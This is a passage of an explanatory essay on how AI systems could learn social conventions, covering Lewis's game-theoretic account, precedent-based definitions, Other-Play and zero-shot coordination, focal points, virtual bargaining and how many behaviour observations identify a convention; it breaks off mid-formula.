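# Learning cultural conventions from human behaviour data

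## What is a social convention, and how could a machine learn one?

A social convention is a pattern of behaviour that members of a group follow because each expects the others to, even though a different pattern would have worked as well or nearly as well. Common examples are table manners, dress codes, road rules, money and the words of a language. Conventions matter to artificial intelligence because machines that drive, talk or work alongside people operate in groups that already have them. Researchers disagree about how a machine could learn them.

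Drivers keep right in the United States and left in Britain. Either rule prevents head-on collisions as long as everyone on the road follows the same one.

In the second case, a host offers a guest another helping and the guest says no. In some households, that answer is final. In others, even a hungry guest politely declines once or twice before accepting, so the host offers again. Under either custom, a hungry guest gets more food and a full guest is left in peace, as long as the host and guest follow the same one. If they don't, a hungry guest goes without, or a full guest has to turn down the same dish three times.

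In both cases the sensible action depends on what other people do and expect, and equally reasonable groups have settled on different answers.

### Conventions as equilibria

Most later discussion of social convention starts from the philosopher David Lewis's *Convention* (1969). *Convention for One Thought* (2026) still calls his account arguably the received view, but argues that a single person can also have conventions, to coordinate with a past or future self.

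Lewis analyses such cases as coordination problems, in which people can fit their actions together in more than one way and care more about the fit than about which way they choose. For two drivers who meet on a narrow road, the payoffs might look like this, with the first driver's payoff given first:

| | Second driver keeps left | Second driver keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
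| **First driver keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose both keep left. A driver who moves to the right alone drops from 1 to 0, so neither has a reason to move. The same is true if both keep right. Game theorists call a set of strategies an equilibrium when no player gains by deviating alone, and this game has two in which the drivers always pass safely. (In a third, each driver tosses a coin, and they fail to pass safely half the time.)

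A driver who thinks the other driver will keep right with probability *q* expects a payoff of *q* from keeping right and 1 − *q* from keeping left, so keeping right is better whenever *q* is above one half. A newcomer does not know *q*, and cannot work it out from the table because the payoffs are symmetric and *q* depends on how other drivers behave.

Offering a second helping has much the same structure, except that the players have different roles. The guest's first "no" is either sincere or a formality, and the host either accepts it or asks again. Lewis allows for conventions with different roles. In his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes, and residents settled on a rule that the original caller would ring back while the other person waited.

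The full definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets it out, concerns a regularity R among the members of a population who keep meeting the same kind of situation. R is a convention if the following conditions hold and are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on:

1. Everyone follows R.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to follow R.
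3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences over the possible combinations of actions.
4. Everyone wants all to follow R, so long as all but one at least already do.
5. There is some incompatible regularity R′ that everyone would want all to follow on the same terms.

The fifth condition makes a convention arbitrary. The fourth requires more than an equilibrium. Lewis imagines people who dress like the majority but enjoy having a few badly dressed neighbours to sneer at. None of them would gain by dressing differently, so they are in equilibrium, but Lewis denies that their way of dressing is a convention because they do not want everyone to conform.

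Legal penalties do not change the analysis much. The highway patrol gives American drivers an extra reason to keep right, but Lewis points out that he would drive on the left, regardless of the patrol, if he expected everyone else to do so. Some alternatives can also be better than others, as long as each is good enough that everyone would go along with it if the rest did.

According to Lewis, precedent keeps a convention going. Someone who has driven around the United States and seen almost every car on the right infers that other drivers have seen the same, and so expects the next driver to keep right. Lewis is not sure he could cite a particular occasion, but he has a general belief drawn from a large sample that he has no reason to think unusual. This is close to what a statistical learner would have. He reports that new residents of Oberlin learned the telephone rule either from other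 people or by experience.

Critics have attacked almost every part of this definition. In Margaret Gilbert's example, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a social circle has a convention of sending thank-you notes even though hardly anyone still sends them. Robert Sugden argues that respect for possession can be a convention without solving a coordination problem, because someone who holds an item and is ready to fight for it would rather others gave way than fought back.

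The common-knowledge condition matters most for machines. In *Imitation and conventional communication*, Moore (2012) objects that infants begin to use words at around 14 months, when they can hardly grasp a chain of beliefs about beliefs. Lewis accepted that a child who conforms without understanding why is not a party to the convention. Moore thinks this requirement is too strict and that children can learn conventions by imitation. If he is right, a machine could take part in a convention without any theory of coordination problems.

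### Conventions as precedent

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) define a convention by precedent, without reference to payoffs. They follow the philosopher Ruth Millikan in counting a pattern of behaviour as a convention when people reproduce it because of the weight of precedent. People reproduce a pattern, in this sense, when they would have acted differently had its source been different. This does not require exact copying. For example, a factory that cuts bolts to fit existing nuts reproduces their thread gauge without copying the nuts themselves.

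Their formal version treats a person as something like a language model, which predicts its next action from its present situation and its memories. Suppose the memories *m* contain records of people responding to a situation *o* with an action *a*, such as saying "hello" on picking up the telephone. Now rewrite those records so that everyone responds with *a′* instead, and call the result *m′*. Leaving out some notation for the actor's working state, the actor is sensitive to convention if two inequalities hold:

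- *p*(*a* | *o*, *m′*) < *p*(*a* | *o*, *m*)
- *p*(*a* | *o*, *m′*) < *p*(*a′* | *o*, *m′*)

The old response becomes less likely than it was, and less likely than the new one. In Leibo and colleagues' example, a person whose every memory of "hello" was replaced by a memory of "duck duck duck" would start greeting people with "duck duck duck".

Nobody can make that edit to a person, but an engineer can do something close to it with a machine by changing the training records or the examples in a prompt and checking whether the behaviour changes to match. The definition can therefore also be used as a test. The definition excludes skills, which people copy because they work. Moore makes the same distinction using the example of a chimpanzee that cracks nuts with a hammer stone. The method depends on the stone's weight, so an ape living alone could in principle discover it, but a person living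 alone could not discover what a French baker will understand by "croissant".

Both accounts treat driving on one side of the road as a convention, but they differ on other cases. Christmas decorations are red and green because earlier ones were. For Leibo and colleagues, that is enough to make the colours a convention, but Lewis would also require them to solve a coordination problem. The precedent account therefore covers more cases, but it explains less about why anyone would mind a departure from custom. Leibo and colleagues explain this through sanctions, their term for any words or actions that convey social approval or disapproval. They call a behaviour normative when a conventional pattern of sanctioning across most of a society encourages it or discourages the alternative. Driving on the correct side is both conventional and normative. Good woodworking can be normative without being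 conventional, because people praise it but its quality also depends on whether the joints hold.

### Social norms and moral rules

A social norm is a standard of conduct that a group enforces by approving of people who comply or disapproving of people who don't. Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), separates norms from conventions by the kind of game each solves. Conventions, which she says include traffic rules and etiquette, solve coordination games, where conforming is in each person's own interest. Social norms apply to mixed-motive games, where people could gain together but each is tempted to do something else.

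The standard mixed-motive game is the prisoner's dilemma. Each player does best by defecting while the other cooperates, so both defect, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes Bicchieri's account of how a norm of cooperation changes the game. A player who expects enough others to cooperate, and believes that they expect the same of her, comes to prefer mutual cooperation to taking advantage. In the new game, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. If her expectations fail, she goes back to the original game.

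Conventions and social norms are hard to separate in practice. Lewis thought that conventions tend to become norms, because people who see someone break a convention see him act against both his own preferences and theirs, and they reproach him. Gilbert replied that a tendency to attract reproach does not make reproach part of what a convention is. Researchers also disagree about what a norm requires. Bicchieri allows that some social norms go unenforced, whereas Leibo and colleagues define norms by sanctioning. For Geoffrey Brennan and three co-authors, norms depend instead on attitudes, and a principle is a norm in a group when many members personally endorse it and many know that the others do. The second helping could be either a convention or a social norm. It is a convention as long as a mistake causes only confusion over food, and it becomes a social norm once people think badly of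 a guest who accepts too quickly.

Moral rules are a further category, which Bicchieri notes people may obey regardless of what others do. The psychologist Elliot Turiel and his followers tried to distinguish moral rules from conventions by how people judge violations. In their studies, people tend to judge pushing a child off a swing as serious, wrong in other places and times, and wrong even if authorities permit it, and they cite the harm as the reason. They do not judge chewing with an open mouth this way.

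Researchers dispute whether that contrast holds in general. Kelly and Stich (2007) used cases from adult life, including spanking and the abuse of prisoners, and got answers that departed from the usual pattern. A reply, *Attacking The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, objects that the victims in these cases were wrongdoers, and that some people may think authority matters to punishment but not to harming the innocent. The objection is fair for those cases, but the reply also concedes that everyday situations can mix the two kinds of rule. Theriault and Young (2018) go further and doubt that morals form a distinct category at all, at least on the traditional grounds of objectivity, universality and independence from authority.

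Some acts fall under both conventional and moral rules. MoralEdK12's *Social Domain Theory* gives the example of pushing into a queue in Britain or America, which breaks a local custom and is also unfair to the people waiting. Similarly, convention settles which side of the road people drive on, and anyone who then chooses the other side endangers lives. A machine that knew it was wrong to endanger lives could still cause a crash if it didn't know which side to drive on.

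### Ways for a machine to acquire a convention

The simplest way for a machine to learn a convention is for someone to tell it. A programmer can write "keep right" into a car's software, and Leibo and colleagues observe that a user can instruct a system built on a language model to behave as a human janitor would. This works when somebody can state the rule, but for many rules nobody can. For example, people in one culture agree on when a stranger is standing too close, but Leibo and colleagues class this among the implicit norms, which have no single standard wording.

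Imitation learning trains a system on records of behaviour so that it behaves in the same way. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, each record pairs a situation with the action someone took in it, and training adjusts the system to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. A driving system trained this way keeps right because the people in its records did. It can learn to do this without learning the reason for it, and it may do badly in situations the records do not cover.

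Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goals or rewards that would explain observed behaviour. Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, describe it as learning another agent's values by observing what that agent does. The machine can then pursue those goals in situations where it has never seen anyone act. Conventions pose a particular difficulty for this method because different rewards can explain the same behaviour. The behaviour of American drivers fits equally well with a reward for being on the right and a reward for being on the same side as everyone else. A machine that settled on the first explanation would drive on the correct side in America but on the wrong side in Britain.

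In self-play, agents train by playing with copies of themselves, without human data. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, explain why this works in games like Go but can fail in driving. When self-play settles, it reaches an equilibrium. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, any equilibrium strategy is safe against any opponent. But a coordination game may have several incompatible equilibria. For example, cars that train together in a simulator can learn to avoid one another perfectly, yet drive on the wrong side of the road in the society they join. Lerer and Peysakhovich include politeness among the conventions that raise this problem.

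The remaining source is text from large numbers of people. This population-level data records what is usual in a group, not what one person wants. Leibo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the most powerful AI systems had all learned by imitating human language at scale, and that this gave them a good deal of common sense. Their example is a cleaning robot that should throw away stray sweet wrappers but not stray telephones. Researchers in 2016 treated this as a hard specification problem, but a language model already has the information that a telephone is more likely than a wrapper to belong to someone.

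Text has the advantage of containing both examples of conduct and talk about it, but it is selective. Leibo and colleagues point out that people usually mention only the option they favour most, as in "this is how we do it around here", and rarely rank the others. A reader may therefore never learn that everybody would have accepted a second-best option.

### Principles or data

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed three principles for AI systems that would make human behaviour the machine's source of information about what people prefer. In the early version that Sarma and Hay report, they are:

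1. The machine's purpose is to realise human values as fully as possible. It has no purpose of its own, and no built-in wish to protect itself.
2. It starts out uncertain what those values are, and may never become certain.
3. It learns about them by observing the choices people make.

Conventions complicate the third principle. A driver's choice of lane reveals a wish to arrive safely and a belief about what other drivers will do, but very little about which lane the driver prefers. The guest who says "no" may want the food. To interpret either choice correctly, a machine has to know the convention already or learn it along with the person's preferences, probably by observing many people.

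Sarma and Hay suggest starting the machine with the emotional drives that humans share with other mammals, such as attachment, anger and play, so that it can learn the rest from fewer examples. They also hope that a sufficiently capable system would find common ground beneath cultural conflicts, much as two friends who want Indian and Italian food might discover that Thai food satisfies both the taste for spice and the taste for noodles. That hope is more plausible for clashes of taste than for conventions such as which side of the road to drive on, where no third option would suit both British and American drivers.

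Researchers disagree about how much of social conduct a machine can derive from principles and how much it can learn only from data. The answer may vary from case to case, because some conventions are more arbitrary than others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mandy Simons and Kevin Zollman measure arbitrariness partly by how likely a solution was to emerge in the first place. A newcomer with no data might well have guessed Oberlin's rule that the original caller calls back after a call is cut off, because that person had already found the number once. The same newcomer would have an even chance of guessing which side of the road to drive on, and would not know how many refusals to wait for at dinner.

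## Can a convention be worked out from principles alone?

No machine, however capable, can use the payoffs alone to improve on a newcomer's even chance of guessing the correct side of the road.

### The argument from symmetry

Suppose an engineer writes a procedure that takes a description of a coordination game and returns a choice. The description gives the available actions and their payoffs, but leaves out what anyone has done in the past. For the driving game, the argument has four steps:

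1. Swap the words "left" and "right" throughout the payoff table. The table stays the same, because two drivers on the same side still get 1 each and two on different sides still get 0.
2. A procedure that uses only the structure of the table therefore has the same input before and after the swap, so it must treat the two sides alike.
3. The only way to treat them alike and still choose one is to choose at random, with a probability of one half each.
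4. The local drivers already keep to one side, so the procedure matches them half the time.

With *n* interchangeable options, the procedure matches one time in *n*. More computing power makes no difference, because nothing in the table distinguishes the options.

The engineer could avoid the coin toss by adding a rule such as "take whichever option comes first in the list". The machine would then behave consistently, but the side of the road it drove on would depend on the order in which somebody typed the options.

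Self-play chooses arbitrarily between equally good conventions. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, describe robots that can avoid a collision by swerving left or right. Each training run settles on one direction at random. Robots from the same run pass each other safely, but robots from separate runs crash half the time.

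### Other-Play and the lever game

In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) asked what designers should do about this. They imagined several firms whose self-driving cars meet every day in unfamiliar traffic situations. The firms can agree on a training method, but they can't coordinate the strategies it produces. Zero-shot coordination is the task of coordinating at first meeting with a partner one was not trained with.

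Their method, Other-Play, is a change to self-play. Write π₁ and π₂ for the two players' strategies and *J* for the score they can expect together. Self-play looks for the pair of strategies with the highest *J*(π₁, π₂). Other-Play looks for the pair with the highest value of

average over φ of *J*(π₁, φ(π₂)),

where φ is a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping "left" and "right". The average gives every such relabelling equal weight. An agent trained this way cannot count on its partner to break a tie in the same way. In practice, the program gives each agent its own random relabelling at the start of every training episode and otherwise trains as usual.

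Hu and colleagues illustrate the method with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers without talking. They earn a reward only if they choose the same lever. If every lever gives a reward of 1, they can only guess, and each earns 0.1 on average.

If the reward for one lever is cut to 0.9, the nine levers that still give a reward of 1 are interchangeable, so a player who wants one of them has to pick at random. Two such players match one time in nine, so their expected reward is 0.11. The 0.9 lever is unique, and two players who both choose it earn 0.9 every time.

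Mixing the two approaches doesn't help. If each player chooses the odd lever with probability *p* and otherwise picks at random among the nine, they expect

0.9*p*² + (1 − *p*)²/9.

This is 0.11 when *p* is 0, 0.9 when *p* is 1, and never above 0.9 in between. So the principled choice is the lever with the slightly smaller reward.

Ordinary self-play never settles on that lever, because two agents that train together can always learn to earn 1.0. Hu and colleagues ran each method 30 times. The self-play agents earned 1.0 with their training partners but failed with agents from other runs, while the Other-Play agents earned 0.9 with both.

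The researchers also tested the method with people in the cooperative card game Hanabi. Players see one another's cards but not their own, and give limited hints about colour or number. Swapping the colours leaves the game unchanged, so the researchers trained agents to cope with any such swap. Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points out of 25 with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent.

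The sample is small. The players knew Hanabi but were not experts, so they may have had few fixed conventions for the agent to violate. Hu and colleagues say the agent's hinting style was easy to understand but not typical of experienced players.

Some arbitrary codes also survived the training. One Other-Play agent used a hint about any colour at all to mean "play your fifth card". That code works just as well after the colours change places, so Other-Play does not remove it. (A later method, off-belief learning, is aimed at codes of this sort.)

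### A group that already pulls lever three

Suppose the Other-Play agent joins a group of people who have always pulled lever three, one of the nine that give a reward of 1. The members earn 1 whenever they meet one another. The agent pulls the 0.9 lever, so it matches nobody and earns nothing. It would do better on average by guessing among the nine.

The expected reward depends on the partner as well as the strategy:

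| | Partner trained by Other-Play | Partner from a separate self-play run | Member of the lever-three group |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pull the 0.9 lever** | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| **Pull one of the nine at random** | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| **Pull lever three** | 0 | 0.11 | 1 |

The best row depends on the column, and nothing in the payoffs tells an agent which column it is in.

Hu and colleagues explicitly assume that the partners are also agents designed for zero-shot coordination, and they distinguish this problem from that of an agent joining an existing group. For the second problem, they point to methods such as observationally augmented self-play, which uses a small amount of observed behaviour to steer training towards the group's equilibrium.

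Treutlein and colleagues similarly argue that an agent joining a random team of self-play agents should choose among the nine levers at random, whereas an agent whose partners are all solving the same problem should pull the 0.9 lever. So even a choice worked out from principles depends on an assumption about the other players.

### Ties that remain after Other-Play

Hu and colleagues argued that if designers cannot share labels, the best they can do is all use Other-Play. Treutlein and colleagues tested that claim by turning it into a formal problem called label-free coordination. Each designer receives a randomly relabelled copy of the same game, trains a set of agents on it and keeps one. The kept agents then play together. The best algorithm is the one that gives the highest average score when every designer uses it.

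Other-Play can fall short when it has more than one best strategy, because its original proof assumed there was only one. In one counterexample, two agents each pull one of two levers in each of two rounds. They gain 1 in a round if they match and lose 1 if they don't. After the first round, each sees which lever the other pulled.

In the first round, each agent picks one of the two levers at random. If the agents fail to match, they still have no way to break the tie, so they choose at random again. If they match, they can match again by both repeating their choice or both switching to the other lever.

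Each plan has an expected total of 0.5. The first round averages 0, but half the time the agents match, which guarantees a gain of 1 in the second. If one agent repeats and the other switches, however, every match in the first round leads to a failure in the second, and the expected total falls to −0.5. The two plans score equally well under Other-Play, and in the experiments some training runs learned one while others learned the other.

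Agents that adapt to each other on the spot still need a shared understanding of what to do next, even after they have matched once.

Treutlein and colleagues repair the method with a tie-breaking rule. The program scores each strategy by passing records of its play through a neural network with random but fixed settings, and every designer picks the strategy with the highest score. They prove that this solves the label-free problem but consider it an unsatisfactory answer to zero-shot coordination. Designers who share an arbitrary ranking have in effect agreed on a convention in advance, which zero-shot coordination is meant to avoid.

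Some ties have a more natural solution. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that a common preference for simplicity could justify repeating a choice that worked. In another of their games, the best strategies under Other-Play require one particular player to give way after a failed match, and the choice of player looks arbitrary. They propose letting designers share high-level ideas but not implementation details, though they admit that the line between the two is vague.

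There is also a practical limit, because someone has to tell the program which options are interchangeable. *OvercookedV2* (2025), which tests agents in simulated kitchens, points out that no single list of symmetries covers every kitchen. For example, "up" and "down" may be interchangeable in a symmetrical kitchen but not in others.

### When one option is better or safer

Few real conventions are as symmetrical as the driving table. Often one option is slightly better, so someone reasoning from principles can choose it. But even weak evidence about which option the group uses outweighs a small advantage.

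Suppose two drivers who both keep left get 1.1 each, perhaps because the view is better, and two who both keep right still get 1. As before, let *q* be the probability that the next driver keeps right. Keeping left is better when 1.1(1 − *q*) is greater than *q*, that is, when *q* is below about 0.52. The threshold was 0.5 with equal payoffs, so a ten per cent advantage hardly moves it. A newcomer with no information should keep left, but one who has seen a few cars keep right should do the same.

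Sometimes principles conflict with each other. The standard example is the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but either can catch a hare alone. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) uses a version with these payoffs:

| | Second hunter goes for stag | Second hunter goes for hare |
|---|---|---|
| **First hunter goes for stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
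| **First hunter goes for hare** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

It is an equilibrium for both hunters to hunt stag, and another for both to hunt hare. The stag equilibrium is payoff-dominant, because both hunters get more from it. But a hunter who hunts stag gets nothing if the other hunts hare, whereas one who hunts hare gets at least 2 whatever the other does.

If the other hunter goes for stag with probability *q*, the expected payoff is 4*q* for stag and *q* + 2 for hare, so stag is better only when *q* is above two thirds. A hunter with no idea what the other will do might put *q* at one half, and should then choose hare. Game theorists call the hare equilibrium risk-dominant for this reason.

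A machine working from principles would have to know which principle its partner follows. According to *Focal Points and Payoff Information*, it is well established that people coordinate successfully on payoff-dominant equilibria when their interests do not conflict. A machine could use that finding, but it would then be relying on data about human behaviour, even if the data are very general.

Neither principle helps with the original driving game, where both the payoffs and the risks are equal. The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten developed a general theory for choosing among equilibria. Treutlein and colleagues note that its answers do not depend on how the game is labelled. The theory therefore cannot be used to choose between driving on the left and driving on the right.

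### Focal points

People often do better than the symmetry argument implies, because real options have names and associations. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that people who cannot communicate look for a focal point, an option that stands out and that each can expect the other to notice. In his best-known example, two people have lost each other in New York and must guess where to meet.

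*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler case. Two people win a prize if they name the same number between 1 and 100. Only 100 of the 10,000 possible pairs win, yet people often converge on 1, 50 or 100.

Focal points are compatible with the symmetry argument because they use information that the payoff table leaves out, such as labels. *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* explains that in standard theory, changing the labels does not change the game. Whether a machine can work out focal points from principles is a separate question. One candidate principle is to choose the odd one out, as Other-Play does with the 0.9 lever.

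Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024), in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, tested whether people use that principle. They offered students in San Diego $5 for choosing the same item as an anonymous partner. When the items were James Buchanan, Franklin Pierce and Tianjin, 64% chose Tianjin, the only city in a list with two little-known American presidents. When the items were Abraham Lincoln, George Washington and Shanghai, only 38% chose Shanghai, and the rest split between the presidents.

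The students could easily see which item was different. When the researchers asked another group to identify it, 92% chose Shanghai. But when famous names were available, people seem to have gone back to guessing which name others would think of. A machine that always chose the odd one out would do fairly well with the obscure presidents and little better than chance with the famous ones. Deciding when to use the principle would require information about who is famous among these students and how fame affects their choices.

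An earlier study, *Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010), compared two theories of how people find focal points. According to cognitive hierarchy theory, people predict what others would pick if they didn't think much about it, and act on that prediction. According to team reasoning, people look for a rule that would benefit everyone if everyone followed it. One of the two experiments supported team reasoning and the other cognitive hierarchy theory.

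Gneezy and Rottenstreich report that Dutch participants chose from Mannheim, Berlin, Brussels, Lisbon and Madrid, and 44% picked Mannheim, the only city on the list that is not a capital. English participants chose from Calais, Berlin, Paris, Prague and Rome, and 61% picked Paris. The two groups saw different lists, so nationality may not explain the difference. Still, a newcomer who understood both theories perfectly would not have known which one to apply.

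Aharon and colleagues gave more than 20 language models questions from the same research. They scored how closely the models' answers agreed with one another, so a high score does not prove that a model would choose what people choose. In their main comparison, open-weight models were competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham questions when the task was to coordinate.

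More reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, often produced a long rationale and then chose the first item in a randomly ordered list. A prompt asking for the option most culturally relevant to humans did help, raising agreement to the human level or above. Stronger models might behave differently, but this is what one would expect if the models could reason well enough but lacked a cue about which knowledge to use.

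Focal points can also rest on precedent, as Schelling recognised. An option may stand out simply because people chose it last time. In that case, a machine needs a record of what the group did to find the focal point.

### Virtual bargaining

Chater (2023), in *How could we make a social robot?*, argues instead that people coordinate without talking by imagining the agreement they would reach if they could negotiate, and then acting on it. He calls this virtual bargaining.

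His main evidence comes from a game with three boxes. Each box contains either a banana, which earns both players points, or a scorpion, which loses them points. One player, the sender, knows what is in the boxes and can place a single token on one of them. The other, the receiver, then decides which boxes to open.

When both players know that there is only one banana, the sender marks it with a token. Six codes could link the token's position to the banana's, and all of them would convey the same information. But "mark the banana" is the simplest, and it works for any number of boxes.

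When there are two bananas and one scorpion, senders usually mark the scorpion instead, and receivers open the other two boxes. The token's meaning reverses even though players have no shared history, since they get a new anonymous partner for every trial. If the receiver can open only one box, senders typically go back to marking a banana. They also use the reversed signal much less when they know the receiver doesn't know how many bananas there are.

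This is probably the best case for principles, since strangers arrive at a new convention without having seen each other play. They can do so because some possible codes are simpler or more useful than others, whereas in driving either side of the road works equally well.

Virtual bargaining does not settle the choice between equally good conventions. Two drivers who imagined a negotiation would quickly agree to keep to the same side, but neither would mind which. Each might imagine tossing a coin to decide, but their imagined tosses could give different results.

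The convention that seems most reasonable may also differ from the one a group follows. If a host and a guest could discuss second helpings in advance, they would presumably agree that "no" means no, because that is the simplest code. A machine that reasoned this way would leave guests hungry in households where people decline twice before accepting.

Chater allows for this by treating precedent as one influence on a virtual bargain. He compares the process to case law, in which each decision draws on earlier ones and influences later ones. He also stresses that both parties must reason from common knowledge. If one of them uses private information, or an inference too clever for the other to make, the two may imagine different agreements. People can assume they share a good deal with others because of their common biology and upbringing, but an AI system can't, so its designers have to build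 in that knowledge or the system has to learn it.

### Asking and adapting

In practice, a machine can often learn a convention by asking someone, or by trying something and seeing what happens. Asking may settle the matter immediately, but the answer is information about the group, so the machine has not worked out the convention from principles. Questions also depend on conventions, so a host who asks a guest "are you sure?" may get another polite refusal.

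Trial and error can work too. Treutlein and colleagues describe an older algorithm by Craig Boutilier in which agents choose at random among equally good actions until they coordinate. A newcomer to the lever-three group could try, in random order, the nine levers that give a reward of 1. If it learns only whether each attempt matched, it will need five attempts on average. If it can see which lever its partner pulled, one attempt is enough.

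The harm a failed attempt can do is important. A host who misreads a refusal can offer again, but a driver who tries the wrong side of the road may crash before correcting the mistake. Principles can help by identifying an action that is safe under any convention. The robots that Treutlein and colleagues describe can avoid a collision by slowing down instead of swerving, so they don't have to guess which way the other robot will go. Slowing down is safer than choosing the 0.9 lever, which gives a reward only if the partner chooses it too.

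Training can also prepare a machine for several conventions at once. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, tested four agents that each had to reach a different goal on a small grid. The agents can divide the four goals in 24 ways. Agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 990 with their training partners but only 77 with agents from separate runs.

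Kang and colleagues then trained an agent with partners that had learned to avoid particular situations and so completed the task in other ways. This agent scored 957 with agents from separate runs of the same method. Every agent can see the whole grid, so it can presumably watch where the others are going and head for a free goal. It has learned to fit in with many arrangements and can tell from the other agents' moves which one to use.

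### How principles and facts divide the work

Principles narrow the set of possible conventions, and facts about the group determine which of the remaining ones it uses. In the lever game, two players each choose one of ten levers, so there are 100 possible combinations. The payoffs rule out the 90 in which the players choose different levers, leaving ten. Seeing one member of the group pull lever three is then enough to identify the group's convention, provided that all members pull the same lever.

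The payoffs reduce the driver's four combinations to two, and the driver then only needs to know which side the locals use. The driver can learn this by watching them, asking one of them or reading about the country.

The convention for accepting a second helping is harder to learn than which side of the road to drive on. Principles imply that the host and guest should interpret a refusal the same way, and that a hungry guest should be able to eat and a full guest to stop. They do not determine how many times a hungry guest should refuse before accepting. A driver can learn which side to use from a few passing cars, but a host may need several dinners to find out whether a second "no" is final.

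## How much behaviour data does it take to pick out a convention?

A newcomer who has narrowed the possibilities to two conventions needs only a few observations to choose between them, if people usually follow the one they have.

### Counting observations

Suppose a driver arrives in a country and thinks people there are equally likely to drive on the left or the right. Each car the driver sees has a one in ten chance of being on the wrong side, perhaps because it is overtaking or getting round a parked lorry.

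The first car the newcomer sees is on the right. If the local convention is to keep right, the chance of seeing this was 0.9, and if it is to keep left, the chance was 0.1. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of these two numbers, which is nine. Each further car on the right multiplies them by nine again:

| Cars seen, all on the right | Odds that the convention is "keep right" | Probability |
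|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 81 to 1 | 98.8% |
| 3 | 729 to 1 | 99.9% |

A car on the left divides the odds that the convention is to drive on the right by nine, so it cancels out one car on the right. A newcomer who goes by the first car will be wrong 10% of the time, and one who goes by the majority of the first three will be wrong about 3% of the time.

Having more options adds little to the amount of data needed if each observation shows the choice directly. If members of the group that always pulls lever three began to slip one time in ten, pulling one of the other nine levers at random, a newcomer who saw one pull could be 90% sure of the convention, and one who saw two pulls of the same lever could be 99.9% sure.

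How consistently drivers follow the convention matters much more. If 10% of drivers deviate, a newcomer needs to see about four cars on average to reach odds of 729 to 1 in favour of either convention. If 40% deviate, each car changes the odds by a factor of only 1.5, and the newcomer needs to see about 85.

Ambiguous actions also slow learning. Suppose half of all dinner guests are still hungry when the host offers a second helping. Only the full guests refuse the first offer if "no" means no, but every guest refuses it if the custom is to refuse once out of politeness. Each first refusal therefore only doubles the odds in favour of the polite custom, and a host needs ten refusals in a row to pass 729 to 1. Offering again is more informative, because a guest who refuses and then accepts is following the polite custom.

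The calculation assumes that the true convention is one of the candidates and that the observations are independent. Ten cars overtaking the same tractor, for example, all move over for the same reason, so they count as closer to one observation than to ten.

### Observationally augmented self-play

Drivers can only keep left or right, so the candidates are easy to list, but most games have too many equilibria for that. Lerer and Peysakhovich designed observationally augmented self-play for these games. Before their agent joins a group that already has a convention, it trains in a simulator and receives a small set of observations. Each observation pairs a situation *s* with the action *a* that a group member took in it.

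The method assumes that the group is playing some equilibrium, so the observations only have to distinguish that equilibrium from the others. A game usually has far fewer equilibria than possible patterns of behaviour, so a few observations can be enough even though they cannot show how the members behave in every situation. In a small game, the agent could list every equilibrium and choose the one that makes the observed actions most probable. In a large game, it has to find an equilibrium through self-play and use the observations to influence which one it finds.

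To show why this might work, Lerer and Peysakhovich analyse a simple learning rule called best-response dynamics. Two players take turns switching to the best strategy against the other's current one, until neither can do better by switching. The equilibrium they reach depends on their starting strategies. The starting strategies that lead to a given equilibrium form its basin of attraction.

Suppose five players each choose A or B, and each earns one point for every other player who makes the same choice. The real group always chooses A, but training starts with one simulated player on A and four on B. The player on A switches, and everyone ends up on B. If the agent has observed three of the members who were simulated on B choosing A, and changes their starting choices to match, then four players start on A, the fifth switches to A, and training ends at the group's convention.

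The observations should affect only the starting point. If the program forced one player to choose A throughout, the other four could settle on B and have no reason to switch, which would create an equilibrium that the real game doesn't have.

Lerer and Peysakhovich's theorem applies to games with strategic complements. In these games, the more closely one player follows a convention, the more closely the other player's best response follows it too. If the dynamics also always settle down, then adding observations of a convention has two effects:

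- Every starting point that already led to the convention still does.
- For at least one situation, an observation of what the group does there brings in a starting point that used to lead elsewhere.

The first part holds because correcting a starting point moves it closer to the convention. The partner's best response is then at least as close as it would have been, and so is the reply to that, so the corrected run cannot end up further away than the original. For the second part, if a starting point leads elsewhere, we can correct it one situation at a time until the player is following the convention. One of these corrections must have moved the starting point into the basin, and observing that situation would do the same.

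The theorem does not give the number of observations an agent needs. It covers only two players, and it assumes that every observation is a true sample of the convention. An observation of a driver who was overtaking could push training toward the wrong convention.

In the practical version, neural networks choose the actions, so the program cannot simply set the starting action for one situation. Instead, each simulated player *i* trains to maximise

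expected reward + λ × (sum of log π*ᵢ*(*a* | *s*) over the observations of player *i*),

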